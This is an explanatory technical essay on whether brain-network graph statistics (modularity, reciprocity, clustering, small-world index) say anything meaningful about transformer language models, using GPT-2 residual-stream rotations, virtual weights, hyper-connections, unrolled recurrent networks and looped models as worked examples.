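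With an input node and an output node, the graph has 158 nodes, and these rules connect 11,611 pairs of them. There are more edges than connected pairs because, as *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) explains, each head has three separate inputs. The query and the key determine which token positions the head copies from, and the value determines what it copies. Counting three edges for each of the 10,440 pairs that end at a head and one for each of the other 1,171 gives 3 × 10,440 + 1,171 = 32,491 edges.

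Every pair of nodes is connected except the 792 pairs of heads in the same layer. With one undirected edge per connected pair, the graph has a density of 0.94, a clustering coefficient of 0.93 and an average path length of 1.06. Its small-world index is 0.995, and no division into modules has an undirected modularity (Q) above 0. A GPT-2 with random weights would have the same values.

The size of the graph depends on how finely one divides the model. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, treats each of the 36,864 MLP neurons as a separate node. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* goes the other way and copies every component at each token position, so the graph grows with the prompt. These are the edge counts for GPT-2 small:

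| Nodes | Edges |
|---|---|
| 12 blocks | 66 |
| Heads and MLPs, with one input and one output node | 11,611 |
| The same nodes, with separate edges for queries, keys and values | 32,491 |
| A copy of each component at every token position | About 593,000 on average for one task |
| Heads, neurons and the embedding and unembedding matrices | About 633 million |

The stream could also be a node. Twelve components would then each have one arrow to the stream and one arrow back, so the reciprocity would be 1 and all 13 nodes would be strongly connected. By these measures the model would be more recurrent than a fly's brain, but only because the graph merges the stream's successive states into one node. The graph has a path from component 9 through the stream to component 2, although component 2 finishes before component 9 starts.

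### Coordinates of the stream as nodes

One could instead treat the stream as a layer of a perceptron, with a node for each of its coordinates (768 in GPT-2 small). Edges would connect each coordinate to the components that add to it or take input from it, weighted by the absolute values of the corresponding model weights. This is the closest equivalent to the perceptron graphs of Filan and colleagues.

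The choice of coordinates for the residual stream is arbitrary. Elhage and colleagues point out that one can rotate the stream and adjust every matrix that interacts with it without changing the model's behaviour. In their terms, the stream has no privileged basis.

A stream with two coordinates is enough to show the effect on a graph. Components A and B write to it, and later components C and D read from it. At first, A and C use only axis 1, and B and D use only axis 2. We then rotate the stream by 45 degrees and adjust the weights to match.

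| Component | Weights on axes 1 and 2 before | Weights on axes 1 and 2 after |
|---|---|---|
| A (writes) | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| B (writes) | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| C (reads) | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| D (reads) | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 |

Suppose A produces 3 and B produces 1. Before the rotation, the stream holds (3, 1), so C receives 3 and D receives 1. After the rotation, it holds (1.41, 2.83). C still receives 0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 2.83 = 3, and D still receives −0.71 × 1.41 + 0.71 × 2.83 = 1.

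The graph's six nodes are the four components and the two axes. Before the rotation, the graph is two separate chains of equal size, A to axis 1 to C and B to axis 2 to D, so Q is 0.5. After the rotation, all four components connect to both axes with the same absolute weight, which makes the graph complete bipartite, and its best Q is 0.

Intermediate angles give intermediate values, such as a Q of 0.35 for the original division after a 10-degree rotation. Comparing the graph with shuffled copies wouldn't solve the problem, because the weights after the 45-degree rotation all have the same absolute value and shuffling them changes nothing. One researcher could therefore find that a function is clearly modular while another finds that the same function isn't modular at all.

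### When the axes matter

Whether a rotation is exact depends on the normalisation step before each reading. Many models use RMSNorm, which divides the stream's vector by the root mean square of its coordinates and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale. A rotation preserves the vector's length and therefore its root mean square. The learned scales depend on the axes, but they can be folded into the next matrices by multiplying each matrix's weights for a coordinate by that coordinate's scale, which makes the rotation exact. Stretching the stream along one axis would not be exact, because it changes the root mean square.

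GPT-2 uses LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. Wang folds this step into the reading matrices and removes the mean from everything the components write to the stream. The stream's mean is then always zero, so the subtraction has no effect and rotations are exact here too.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tested this on a model whose RMSNorm had a single scale for all coordinates. They randomly rotated the stream and adjusted the matrices. The error on new text changed by much less than it varies between training runs.

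Training tends to favour some axes over others, even though the axes may be irrelevant to what the finished model computes. In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates that sometimes took extreme values. To measure the effect without choosing a threshold, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah used kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. If the basis is arbitrary, each feature points in a random direction and the kurtosis should be 3. It was far higher in the trained model, but almost exactly 3 after a random rotation of the model's activations.

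LayerNorm did not cause the heavy tails, since a model with the single-scale RMSNorm had tails at least as heavy. To test whether the limited precision of computer arithmetic was the cause, the researchers trained models with a fixed random rotation between the stream and its layers. These models performed as well as the original, and the stream's kurtosis was again about 3. The remaining candidate was Adam, the usual training algorithm, which adjusts its step size for each weight separately and so treats the axes as special. The researchers attribute the tails to Adam only provisionally, because there could be another cause.

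A coordinate graph of an ordinary transformer may therefore contain structure that a random rotation would destroy. This structure comes from training, but it probably reflects the optimiser more than anything the model learned about language, and models without the structure work just as well. A method that forces most weights to zero would also favour particular axes, because a rotation turns zeros into nonzero weights.

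Wang's experiments show that important directions don't have to lie along the axes. They measure induction, the ability to continue a sequence by copying what followed the same token earlier. The model sees a block of 128 random tokens twice, and the induction gain is how much better it predicts the second copy than the first. In GPT-2 small, deleting the two coordinates with the largest activity destroyed 57.5% of this gain. Deleting two directions that Wang computed from the weights, without regard to the axes, destroyed 92.3% and harmed the prediction of ordinary text less. The two pairs were almost perpendicular to each other. In the larger Pythia-2.8B, however, the two deletions destroyed about the same share of the gain (83.5% and 85.9%).

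### Virtual weights

Virtual weights avoid the choice of axes. If a component writes with matrix W_out and a later one reads with W_in, their virtual weight is W_in W_out. A rotation R changes these to R W_out and W_in Rᵀ, and the product is

W_in Rᵀ R W_out = W_in W_out,

because rotating forward and then back changes nothing. In the small example, the virtual weight from A to C after the rotation is 0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 0.71 = 1, and from A to D it is −0.71 × 0.71 + 0.71 × 0.71 = 0. The graph of virtual weights has the edges A to C and B to D in either basis, with a Q of 0.5.

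For real components, the virtual weight is a whole matrix, so a graph needs a way to reduce it to one number. Wang uses a score from the 2021 paper by Elhage and colleagues,

coupling = ‖W_in W_out‖ / (‖W_in‖ ‖W_out‖),

where ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The coupling lies between 0 and 1. For components that point in random directions, its square averages 1/d, where d is the number of coordinates, so in GPT-2 small a coupling of about 0.036 is typical of chance.

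These scores depend on training, unlike the unweighted component graph. In a randomly initialised model of GPT-2's shape, about 2% of head pairs scored well above chance and 2% well below, as expected for random directions. After training, among connections through the key input, 55% of pairs scored well above chance and 34% well below. A low score means the later head reads from directions that the earlier head hardly uses. In Pythia-160m, strong couplings appeared within the first 1,000 training steps, and most of the unusually weak ones appeared later.

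Almost every pair of heads has some coupling, so drawing an edge for every nonzero coupling would bring back the complete DAG. Wang therefore keeps a connection only if it is exceptionally strong compared with others of the same kind that span the same number of layers, which leaves 1,051 of the 28,512 candidates. The resulting graph depends heavily on this rule. Keeping everything well above chance would have selected 47% of the candidates, and measuring spread with an ordinary standard deviation instead of Wang's median-based estimate would have removed 61% of the chosen edges.

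Wang then merged the query, key and value connections, ignored their direction, and obtained a graph of 133 heads joined by 717 links, with 11 heads outside it. A search for high modularity (Q) found five communities, with a Q of 0.283. Each spans at least eight of the model's twelve layers, whereas a perceptron's communities are mostly blocks of consecutive layers.

A Q of 0.283 is weak evidence of communities by itself. For a random graph with n nodes and density p, a common approximation for the highest Q is 0.97√((1 − p)/(pn)). With 133 nodes and 717 links, this gives 0.28, so a search for communities in random links would probably find a Q about as high.

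The contents of the communities are much better evidence. The five heads most active in induction all fell into one community of 30 heads and stayed together in all ten runs of the search. Wang then froze the output of those 30 heads at its average value, which removed 94.7% of the induction gain, compared with a median of 1.9% for random groups with the same number of heads in each layer. Freezing only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, so the community contains other heads that matter to the task.

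Results for larger models are harder to interpret. The corresponding community in Pythia-2.8B contains 443 of the 1,024 heads. Removing it destroyed 97.1% of the gain. Removing the layer-matched control group destroyed 90.5%, but half of that group had to come from the community. Removing groups of the same size from outside the community destroyed 2.9%. Wang tested only the community with the induction heads, so the functions of GPT-2's other communities are unknown.

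### What virtual weights leave out

Wang describes the map as showing potential connections, not actual information flow. A high virtual weight means that a component can read what an earlier one writes, but the weights alone don't determine whether it does so on a given input.

A signal arriving through a virtual weight may not change a neuron's output, because many neurons output little or nothing when their input is negative. If the rest of the stream holds a neuron's input at −50, a signal of 1 through a virtual weight of 10 raises it only to −40. A virtual weight also covers only the direct route between two components, and most routes pass through others. A signal can go through or around each block, as *The hidden graphs behind residual connections* explains, so a model with 12 blocks has 2¹², or 4,096, routes from start to finish. Multiplying the virtual weights along a route would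 give its strength only if the blocks in between were linear.

Normalisation can let one component affect another even when the virtual weight between them is zero. In the two-coordinate example, suppose A writes 3 on axis 1 and B writes nothing. RMSNorm divides the stream (3, 0) by 2.12, so C receives 1.41. If B now writes 4 on axis 2, the divisor for (3, 4) rises to 3.54, and C receives only 0.85. B has cut C's input by 40%, though the graph has no edge between them. Wang notes that the divisor is the same for everything a component reads at one position, so the ranking of its incoming connections stays the same. But the strength of a chain of connections varies with the input.

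Attention is the largest omission. Elhage and colleagues separate a head's work into two parts. Its output at token i is

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the stream at token j after normalisation. The matrices W_O and W_V are fixed weights that determine what the head copies. The attention pattern Aᵢⱼ determines how much it copies from each position, and the model computes this pattern afresh for every text. If Aᵢⱼ is 0.9 in one sentence and 0 in another, the same virtual weight matters in the first and not in the second.

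A graph with one node per head must therefore average over texts and positions or ignore the attention pattern. A graph with a node for every head at every position can include the pattern, but then the graph changes with the prompt. Signals that arrive through the query or key affect only the pattern, while those that arrive through the value are copied. Wang's community graph treats all three as the same kind of edge, which hides this difference.

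### The search for modules in OPT

In 2022, researchers looking for modules in Meta's OPT language models abandoned graph modularity because of these difficulties, concluding that it "doesn't really work". They saw no good way to choose the size of an attention layer's graph, since its effective size depends on the number of tokens.

They also looked for bottlenecks, places where one module might pass a short summary to the next. Residual connections complicated the search because they carry the input directly to the output, so the stream stays wide even where a block is narrow. Finally, they compared the activations of two OPT models on ten texts drawn from news articles, machine-learning papers and computer code. In the later layers, texts of the same kind tended to produce more similar activations, but the researchers found no strong evidence for or against modules.

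A commenter objected that graph modularity may be unsuitable even for perceptrons, because it assumes that connections add up. Suppose two units always have equal and opposite outputs, s and −s, and a third unit receives both with a weight of 5. The total effect is 5s − 5s = 0, yet the graph shows a combined connection of strength 10. If the two units instead carry the same signal, their contributions do add up, but the graph counts them as two independent influences.

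The objection applies to transformers too. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons clear information from the stream by writing its negative. A graph based on the size of virtual weights would show the original signal and its cancellation as two strong inputs to any later component that reads from that direction. The commenter suggested using a basis in which all features are perpendicular. A model probably has more features than the stream has coordinates, in which case no such basis exists. Elhage and colleagues point out that halfway through a 50-layer model, the stream carries the output of about 100 times as many neurons as it has coordinates.

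Wang's later results suggest that the 2022 conclusion was too broad. A graph of heads and virtual weights has a fixed size, and analyzing it revealed at least one group with a clear function. But its size is fixed because it leaves out the attention patterns, which were the reason for the 2022 conclusion.

### Do learned connections across depth supply the missing weights?

In an ordinary transformer, the residual stream adds up all earlier outputs with a fixed coefficient of 1, as *Delta Attention Residuals* (2026) notes. Newer designs learn these coefficients, which could serve as edge weights for the component graph.

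Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Hyper-Connections*, replace the single stream with several parallel ones, usually four. Each layer learns how much to take from each stream, how much of its output to add to each, and how to mix the streams. From their update rule, the coefficient with which layer i's output reaches layer j is

w(i→j) = aⱼᵀ Mⱼ₋₁ … Mᵢ₊₁ bᵢ,

where bᵢ lists how strongly layer i adds to each stream, the matrices M describe the mixing in the layers between, and aⱼ lists how much layer j takes from each stream. All these coefficients equal 1 before training, as in an ordinary transformer, so any other value is a result of training. The coefficients can even remove edges. In one arrangement that Zhu and colleagues describe, two successive layers receive the same input and the second gets nothing from the first, so w is 0.

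Training may use less of this freedom than the design allows. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) describes a later version that requires every row and column of each mixing matrix to sum to 1. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) examined three designs with this constraint and found that the largest entry in a typical row stayed close to 1 after training. The streams therefore hardly mixed, and w depended almost entirely on which streams each layer wrote to and read from.

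Attention residuals, a different design, produce the coefficients more directly. Each layer computes a weighted average of earlier sources, with positive weights that add up to 1. According to *Depth Memory* (2026), hyper-connections combine earlier outputs in the streams without keeping each one explicitly, while a full attention-residual model can select from them individually. The full version takes a lot of memory, so *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes a block version that groups consecutive outputs. A weight on a group doesn't show how much any one layer in it contributed.

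*Multi-Stream Attention Residuals* (2026) maps such weights for a 10-billion-parameter model, averaged over the tokens of several texts. Attention layers spread their weight over many depths and continued to draw on the embedding and early blocks. MLPs after the first block also drew on the embedding, but mainly through two of the four streams. The ordinary component graph can't show these differences because its coefficients are all 1. But the weights change with the input, and averaging hides this. A connection with a weight of 0.9 on half of the tokens and 0.1 on the others has the same average as one that is always 0.5.

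Learned coefficients are thus real edge weights between layers, but they don't measure how much one layer affects another. They scale a layer's output before the next layer's matrices select from it, so a layer with a coefficient of 1 still doesn't directly affect the next if the virtual weight between them is zero. Hyper-connections with fixed coefficients also share the rescaling problem of perceptron graphs. Multiplying every entry of bᵢ by 10 and dividing the layer's output matrix by 10 makes all the layer's edges ten times as heavy without changing what the model computes.

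Attention residuals start with equal weights on all available sources, which favours early layers because more layers can draw on them. The first layer takes all its input from the embedding, the second takes half from each of two sources, and so on. Over 12 layers, the embedding receives a total weight of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/12 = 3.1, while the last source receives 1/12, or 0.08. The embedding therefore looks like a hub before the model has learned anything, so a fair test would compare the trained weights with these starting values. Density remains uninformative in the full version, because no weight is ever exactly zero and the graph is therefore still a complete DAG.

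## Can unrolling a recurrent network or folding a transformer make them comparable?

We can unroll a recurrent network that runs for a limited time into a DAG with one copy of each neuron per time step, and the DAG computes exactly the same thing. For this reason, people often call the contrast between recurrent brains and layered networks superficial. *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) concludes from unrolling that recurrence is not the key ingredient missing from artificial models of vision, since a feedforward network can solve any task that a recurrent one can.

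Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Going in circles is the way forward*, had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same equivalence. They regard feedforward networks as a special case of recurrent networks, one without cycles, and point out that many recurrent networks would be too deep to fit in a brain once unrolled. A brain can reuse the same synapse at every step, whereas an unrolled network needs a new copy each time. The two sides agree about what the networks can compute, but graph statistics depend on how the network is represented as a graph, and unrolling produces a very different graph.

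### Two neurons that excite each other

Take two neurons, A and B, each with a synapse onto the other. The reciprocity of this graph is 1, and both neurons belong to one strongly connected component. Now let the circuit run for four time steps and draw a copy of each neuron for each step. The synapse from A to B becomes three arrows, from A₁ to B₂, A₂ to B₃ and A₃ to B₄, and so does the synapse from B to A. The result is two separate chains:

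A₁ → B₂ → A₃ → B₄,

B₁ → A₂ → B₃ → A₄.

Reciprocity is now 0, every strongly connected component is a single node, and the graph has split into two disconnected chains. The maximum modularity Q has risen from 0 to 0.5, with the two chains as communities. Each chain alternates between the two neurons, so these communities don't correspond to any part of the circuit.

Neurons also keep some of their activity from one moment to the next. We can show this persistence with arrows from A₁ to A₂, B₁ to B₂ and so on, which join the two chains. Speidel and colleagues include the same arrows when they draw a time-varying network as a DAG. The identity path plays the same role in a residual network. *Bridging the Gaps Between Residual Learning, Recurrent Neural Networks and Visual Cortex* (Liao and Poggio, 2016) describes a recurrent layer that follows the residual rule with the same function at every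 step. The match with neurons is not exact, because their activity fades. In the equations that Borst used for such a pair, a neuron keeps about 90% of its activity over a tenth of its time constant, so the persistence arrow has a weight of about 0.9, while the identity path has a weight of exactly 1.

With persistence included, each copy of a neuron has an arrow to both copies in the next step. If all the weights are equal, 12 time steps produce the earlier 12-layer network without modules, but only two units wide. Cutting it into three blocks of four steps gives a Q of 0.48, and a run of 96 steps allows a Q of 0.80. The modularity of a two-neuron circuit would depend on how long someone runs it or how finely they divide the time.

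The result also depends on the order of updates. Liao and Poggio remark that unrolling a graph with cycles "is not well defined". If A updates first in each step and B responds to A's new value, the arrows between A and B form a single chain, A₁ → B₁ → A₂ → B₂ and so on. Each persistence arrow then skips one node and completes a triangle. The clustering coefficient is 0.5 away from the ends of the chain, whereas with simultaneous updates it is 0 everywhere.

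According to *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020), unrolling n units over t steps adds (t − 1) × n nodes, so the adult fly's brain would grow from 127,978 nodes to 12.8 million over 100 steps. Unrolling would not change what the brain computes, but if all neurons updated simultaneously, the graph's reciprocity and small-world index would both fall to 0, and its largest strongly connected component would shrink from most of the brain to one node.

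### What unrolling preserves

Unrolling does preserve the number of routes of each length, provided the original graph includes the persistence arrows. The number of k-step routes between two neurons equals the number of paths between their copies k steps apart in the unrolled graph. For instance, the route from neuron A to B and back becomes the path from A₁ through B₂ to A₃.

Unrolling also preserves the matrix that takes activity from one step to the next. For Borst's pair with connection strengths of 0.9 and a time step of a tenth of the time constant, this matrix has 0.9 on the diagonal and 0.09 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 0.99 and 0.81, and the 0.99 corresponds to the slow decay that makes the loop useful as a memory. The adjacency matrix of the whole unrolled graph has only zero eigenvalues, like that of any DAG, so a researcher has to examine the one-step matrix to find the slow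 decay.

Routes can also be more informative than single connections. In *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026) trained small recurrent networks on tasks with a known best solution. In one task, 16 noisy inputs in four groups arrived over five time steps, and the network had to output the group averages. They then added up the routes from each input to each output, giving less weight to longer ones. The resulting table correlated at 0.99 with the best solution, compared with 0.24 for the recurrent weights.

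The comparison exaggerates the difference because hidden units have no natural order. Renumbering them changes the recurrent weight matrix without changing what the network does, so there is no reason for the matrix's entries to line up with those of an input-output table. Renumbering doesn't affect routes from inputs to outputs. A second task gives better evidence that these routes are informative. Its signal arrived only at alternate time steps, and the group structure appeared in routes with an even number of steps and mostly vanished in routes with an odd number, as the timing of the task required.

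Sharma and colleagues add that each way of summing routes assumes particular dynamics and is meaningful only if the network behaves that way.

### Folding layers into one graph

The reverse operation, folding, merges the copies of a unit into a single node. For an unrolled recurrent network this restores the original graph, because every copy of an arrow has the same weight. For an ordinary deep network, someone has to decide which units in different layers count as the same unit and how to combine weights that differ between layers.

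You, Leskovec and colleagues made an early attempt in *Graph Structure of Neural Networks* (2020). In their relational graphs, one input channel and one output channel of a layer form a single node, and each layer is a round in which nodes exchange messages with their neighbours. A fully connected layer becomes a complete graph, and a deep network repeats the exchange over the same graph with new weights in each round. They generated 3,942 such graphs with 64 nodes, turned each into a five-layer perceptron and trained it to classify CIFAR-10 photographs. They did the same with published maps of connections between regions of cat and macaque cortex.

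| Relational graph | Average path length | Clustering coefficient | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete graph | 1.00 | 1.00 | 33.34 ± 0.36 |
| Cat cortex | 1.81 | 0.55 | 33.01 ± 0.22 |
| Macaque visual cortex | 1.73 | 0.53 | 32.78 ± 0.21 |
| Macaque whole cortex | 2.38 | 0.46 | 32.77 ± 0.14 |
| Best graph found | 2.48 | 0.45 | 32.05 ± 0.14 |

Jiaxuan You and colleagues were surprised that the best graph resembled the brains, but called the finding preliminary. The evidence is thin because the cat graph's advantage over the complete graph is within the reported variation, and none of the three brains lies in the region that worked well for every architecture they tried (clustering of 0.43 to 0.50 and path lengths of 1.82 to 2.28). They also held computation constant, which gave sparser graphs wider layers, so width may explain part of the gain. Since they imposed the graphs before training,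 the results show which wiring patterns train well, not which patterns networks learn.

They did fold one ordinary trained perceptron, by combining the weights of all its hidden layers and keeping the strongest connections. The folded graph looked random before training, and afterwards it had moved towards the region of the best graphs without reaching it. But the folding paired unit 1 of one layer with unit 1 of the next, which is arbitrary in a perceptron, because renumbering the units of one layer changes the folded graph but not the function the network computes.

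### Residual coordinates as units

The residual stream removes the arbitrary pairing. Coordinate 1 at one depth continues as coordinate 1 at the next, so one can treat coordinates as persistent units and depth as time, although the coordinates depend on the choice of basis. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, treated the 4,096 coordinates of Llama 3.1 8B this way. They recorded each one before every attention layer and every MLP, at 64 points in total, for the last token of each of 1,000 texts. For most units, the correlation between activity at one point and the next was above 0.8, even in the earliest layers. They did not expect this continuity in a stream without a privileged basis.

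The identity path makes it less surprising. Suppose a block adds a value unrelated to what a coordinate already holds, with three-quarters of its spread. The correlation between the old and new values is then

1/√(1 + 0.75²) = 0.8.

Smaller additions give higher correlations, whether or not the block has learned anything. The same holds for any choice of axes, because the identity path carries all of them forward. (*The hidden graphs behind residual connections* derives the equivalent formula for cosine similarity.)

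Fernando and Guitchounts also plotted each unit's activity against its rate of change and found that units circled in this plane an average of 10.7 times over the depth of the model. When they shuffled the order of the layers, the average was about zero. However, any unit whose activity goes up and down has to circle in such a plot, because activity rises when its rate of change is positive and falls when it is negative. Shuffling the layers breaks this link. A random walk would keep it, so it would have been a stricter control.

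Finally, Fernando and Guitchounts moved the stream of one prompt to other positions and tracked how the remaining layers changed it. After a shift in the middle layers, the stream tended to return towards its original course. This is more like how a recurrent circuit behaves, but they still say that transformers lack the inherent dynamics of recurrent networks.

The main obstacle to folding is that a recurrent network uses the same weights at every step, while an ordinary transformer has different weights in every block. Liao and Poggio call a residual network with shared weights time-invariant and an ordinary one time-variant. Because of this difference, folding can create a cycle in the graph that no signal can travel around. Suppose three coordinates, A, B and C, pass through three blocks. Block 1 copies from C to A, block 2 from B to C, and block 3 from A to B. Folding merges these arrows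 into the cycle A → B → C → A, which is a single strongly connected component. But a signal that starts at A reaches B only in the last block, one that starts at B gets only as far as C, and one that starts at C reaches A and then B. If all three arrows were present in every block, each signal would be back at its start after three blocks.

Averaging connection strengths can also remove a connection that matters in two blocks, because a weight of 1 in one block and −1 in the other average to 0.

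### Models that reuse their layers

Some transformers run the same layers repeatedly, and comparing them with ordinary models shows how much it matters that each layer has its own weights. Liao and Poggio found that residual networks for CIFAR-10 kept most of their accuracy when all steps shared the same weights. Two newer studies tested weight sharing in vision transformers on ImageNet.

Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in Vision Transformers*, noticed that the layers of DINOv2, a widely used image model, fall into a few consecutive groups with similar activity. Similar activity doesn't prove that the layers do the same thing, so they trained a model with only two or three distinct blocks, each of which runs several times, to reproduce the activity of every DINOv2 layer. Byra, Olszowiec and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Single-Block Recurrence in Vision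 Transformers for Image Recognition*, trained single-block models from scratch. In the table, each pair of models runs the same number of blocks per image.

| Model | Blocks in ordinary version | Accuracy | Distinct blocks with reuse | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (base size) | 12 | 84.5% | 3 | 83.0% |
| DINOv2 (base size) | 12 | 84.5% | 2 | 81.2% |
| Large, from scratch | 24 | 80.8% | 1 | 80.5% |
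| Base, from scratch | 12 | 78.9% | 1 | 77.9% |
| Small, from scratch | 12 | 78.2% | 1 | 68.1% |

Wide vision models therefore need few distinct blocks for classification, but narrow ones lose a lot of accuracy with so few. Performance drops more on other tasks, such as labelling every pixel in an image, where the three-block copy of DINOv2 scored 43.0 and the original scored 47.5. The copy's blocks also receive a learned signal indicating their current depth, so they don't follow quite the same rule at every step.

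Jacobs and colleagues also found that untrained vision transformers were easier than trained ones to imitate with reused blocks. So being able to fold a network is not evidence that training made it recurrent. Networks can be folded partly because of their residual architecture, whose blocks may change the stream only a little.

Reusing layers reduces performance more in language models. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models that all ran about 20 layers per token but repeated their middle layers one, two, four or eight times. They estimated that r passes through a block are worth r^0.46 distinct blocks. An exponent of 1 would mean that repetition is as good as new weights, and 0 that it adds nothing. At 0.46, four passes are worth 1.9 distinct blocks. A model with 410 million parameters and four passes performed like an ordinary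 one with 580 million, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary one with a billion. Separate weights at each depth evidently contribute a lot to an ordinary language model's performance, and folding would merge them.

Looped language models also differ in how they use their loops. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) studied four in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. In three, each layer in the loop soon settled into its own state, so the stream went through the same cycle of states on every pass. In the fourth, Ouro, the states kept drifting. In most of the models, each pass went through stages like those of a whole feedforward model, though in models converted from feedforward ones, only the middle stages repeated. According to *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (2026), researchers still disagree about whether looped models should settle at all.

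Folding a looped model is legitimate because its weights are the same on every pass, but the component graph is still uninformative. Take a block of four layers that runs eight times. Unrolled, it has 32 nodes and 32 × 31/2 = 496 edges, with a reciprocity of 0. Folded, it has four nodes, each of which can affect all the others in the same pass or the next, so the reciprocity is 1. Neither value depends on training. The unrolled graph may not have a fixed size either. *Learning from Recurrence* (2026), which converts a one-billion-parameter model into a looped one, draws the number of passes at random for each training step. Once a model's state has settled, extra passes add nodes and edges without changing that state.

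The spectral radius is more useful in looped models because, unlike in layered networks, it describes a real loop and predicts behaviour. In some looped models, the stream after each pass is the sum of one matrix times the previous stream, another matrix times the original input, and nonlinear terms. Blayney and colleagues measured a spectral radius of 0.45 to 0.52 for the first matrix in three converted models, so in the linear part of the update, old activity fades from pass to pass. They then trained small models in which they could set this value. With 0.25, the models remained stable when they ran for more passes than in training. With 1.0, the value a plain identity path gives, the stream kept growing and predictions got worse.

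Repeating layers in a trained model is a simpler case. *The hidden graphs behind residual connections* describes how David Ng ran a group of middle layers twice without retraining. Scores rose by 8.16% on a mathematics benchmark and by 17.72% on one for multi-step reasoning. Repeating a single layer almost always made the model worse, while repeating a group of seven worked well. The post's proposed explanation is that a second pass helps if it makes roughly the same change to the stream as the first and if the group can use its own output as input.

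Repeating the layers changes the graph far more than it changes the model. The component graph has 21 edges among seven layers, and running them twice raises this to 14 × 13/2 = 91 without adding any weights. If we instead fold the two passes together, the seven layers become a strongly connected component with a reciprocity of 1. Other middle layers in an ordinary model might also tolerate repetition, but its component graph does not show this.

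### The loop through generated text

A language model does loop when it generates text. It produces a token, adds it to the text and processes the longer text with the same weights to produce the next one. The component graph already folds over tokens, because each attention head is a single node for all positions.

This folding doesn't create cycles by itself. Attention gives later tokens access to earlier ones, but a head in layer 5 can only use the stream as it was before layer 5, at any position. Information therefore moves to later tokens and higher layers, and it can return to a lower layer only through the chosen token, which becomes the next input. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each choice carries at most about 15 bits (log₂ 32,000), whereas the stream holds hundreds or thousands of numbers.

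In the graph, the loop is one extra arrow from the output node to the input node. Its effect on GPT-2 small's graph, which has 158 nodes and 11,611 connected pairs, depends on the statistic. The largest strongly connected component grows from one node to all 158, a greater share than in the fly's brain. But reciprocity rises only from 0 to 2/11,612, or about 0.0002, because only one pair of nodes has arrows in both directions.

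The closest biological counterpart to the generation loop is the loop through a fly's body, part of which also lies outside the wiring. The generation loop is absent while a model reads text that someone else wrote, so activity recorded on such text can't show the loop's effects.

### Recurrent networks with a wiring cost

Artificial networks can also be recurrent, and recurrent ones allow a fairer comparison with brains. In 2023, Achterberg, Akarca and colleagues trained spatially embedded recurrent networks. In the University of Cambridge's account of the study, Achterberg says that the need to save energy while solving problems can help explain why brains look the way they do.

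Each unit has a position on a three-dimensional grid, and training penalises every connection by

|Wᵢⱼ| × Dᵢⱼ × Cᵢⱼ,

where W is the weight, D the distance between the two units, and C their communicability. Communicability adds up all routes between two units and divides the total for k-step routes by k!, so short routes count most. If two connections have equal weights and communicability but one is four times as long, it costs four times as much. A direct connection also costs more if good routes already join its two units. The trained networks became modular and small-world, and units with similar functions ended up near each other.

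These networks allowed loops from the start, so training could change their reciprocity, clustering and strongly connected components, unlike those of a perceptron or a component graph. Being artificial therefore can't explain why feedforward graphs lack brain-like statistics.

However, the penalty may contribute more to the networks' structure than the task does. *Paying the price for reach* (2025) varied the penalty's strength in networks that had to forage for food as the seasons changed. All the networks reached high accuracy, but those with a stronger penalty were more modular and more small-world, so the task didn't require that structure. *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (2024) trained some networks with only one of the penalty's two parts to separate their effects, which is the kind of control this question needs.

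Later work has replaced the grid with real anatomy. *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases* (2026) places the units at the measured coordinates of neurons in the cortex. *Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* uses the layout of human brain regions and tests the trained networks against brain scans not used in training. The networks predicted the recorded activity only when they were spatially embedded with the regions in their true positions. This is stronger evidence that the networks resemble brains than a matching small-world index, which a wiring penalty can produce on any grid.

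## What do brain-style statistics on language-model activations show?

Recent studies of language models mostly use functional graphs, whose edges are correlations in activity. Correlations have practical advantages over weights. Researchers can compute a correlation between any two parts, even those without a direct connection, so they don't have to decide how to reduce a matrix of virtual weights to one number. Correlations change with training, unlike an unweighted component graph, and they can reflect attention patterns, which virtual weights leave out. Many human brain networks are also functional graphs, built from brain scans, so researchers can apply the same methods to both.

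The architecture still affects the correlations. All layers read from one residual stream, which makes nearby layers similar, and two parts may be correlated only because they receive the same input. If the nodes are coordinates of the stream, the correlations also depend on the choice of axes, as the weights did in the earlier rotation example. Correlation graphs also tend to contain triangles, because two nodes that both correlate strongly with a third tend to correlate with each other.

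### How similar are nearby layers by construction?

The usual measure of how alike two stream vectors are is cosine similarity, their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Let x be the stream before a block and u the update that the block adds. Let r be the length of u divided by the length of x, and θ the angle between them. Then

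x · (x + u) = |x|² (1 + r cos θ),

|x + u|² = |x|² (1 + 2r cos θ + r²),

and dividing the first by |x| |x + u| gives

similarity = (1 + r cos θ) / √(1 + 2r cos θ + r²).

If an update is 30% as long as the stream and at right angles to it, the similarity is 1/√1.09 = 0.96. No update of that length can bring the similarity below 0.95. An update at right angles would have to be 1.7 times as long as the stream to reduce it to 0.5.

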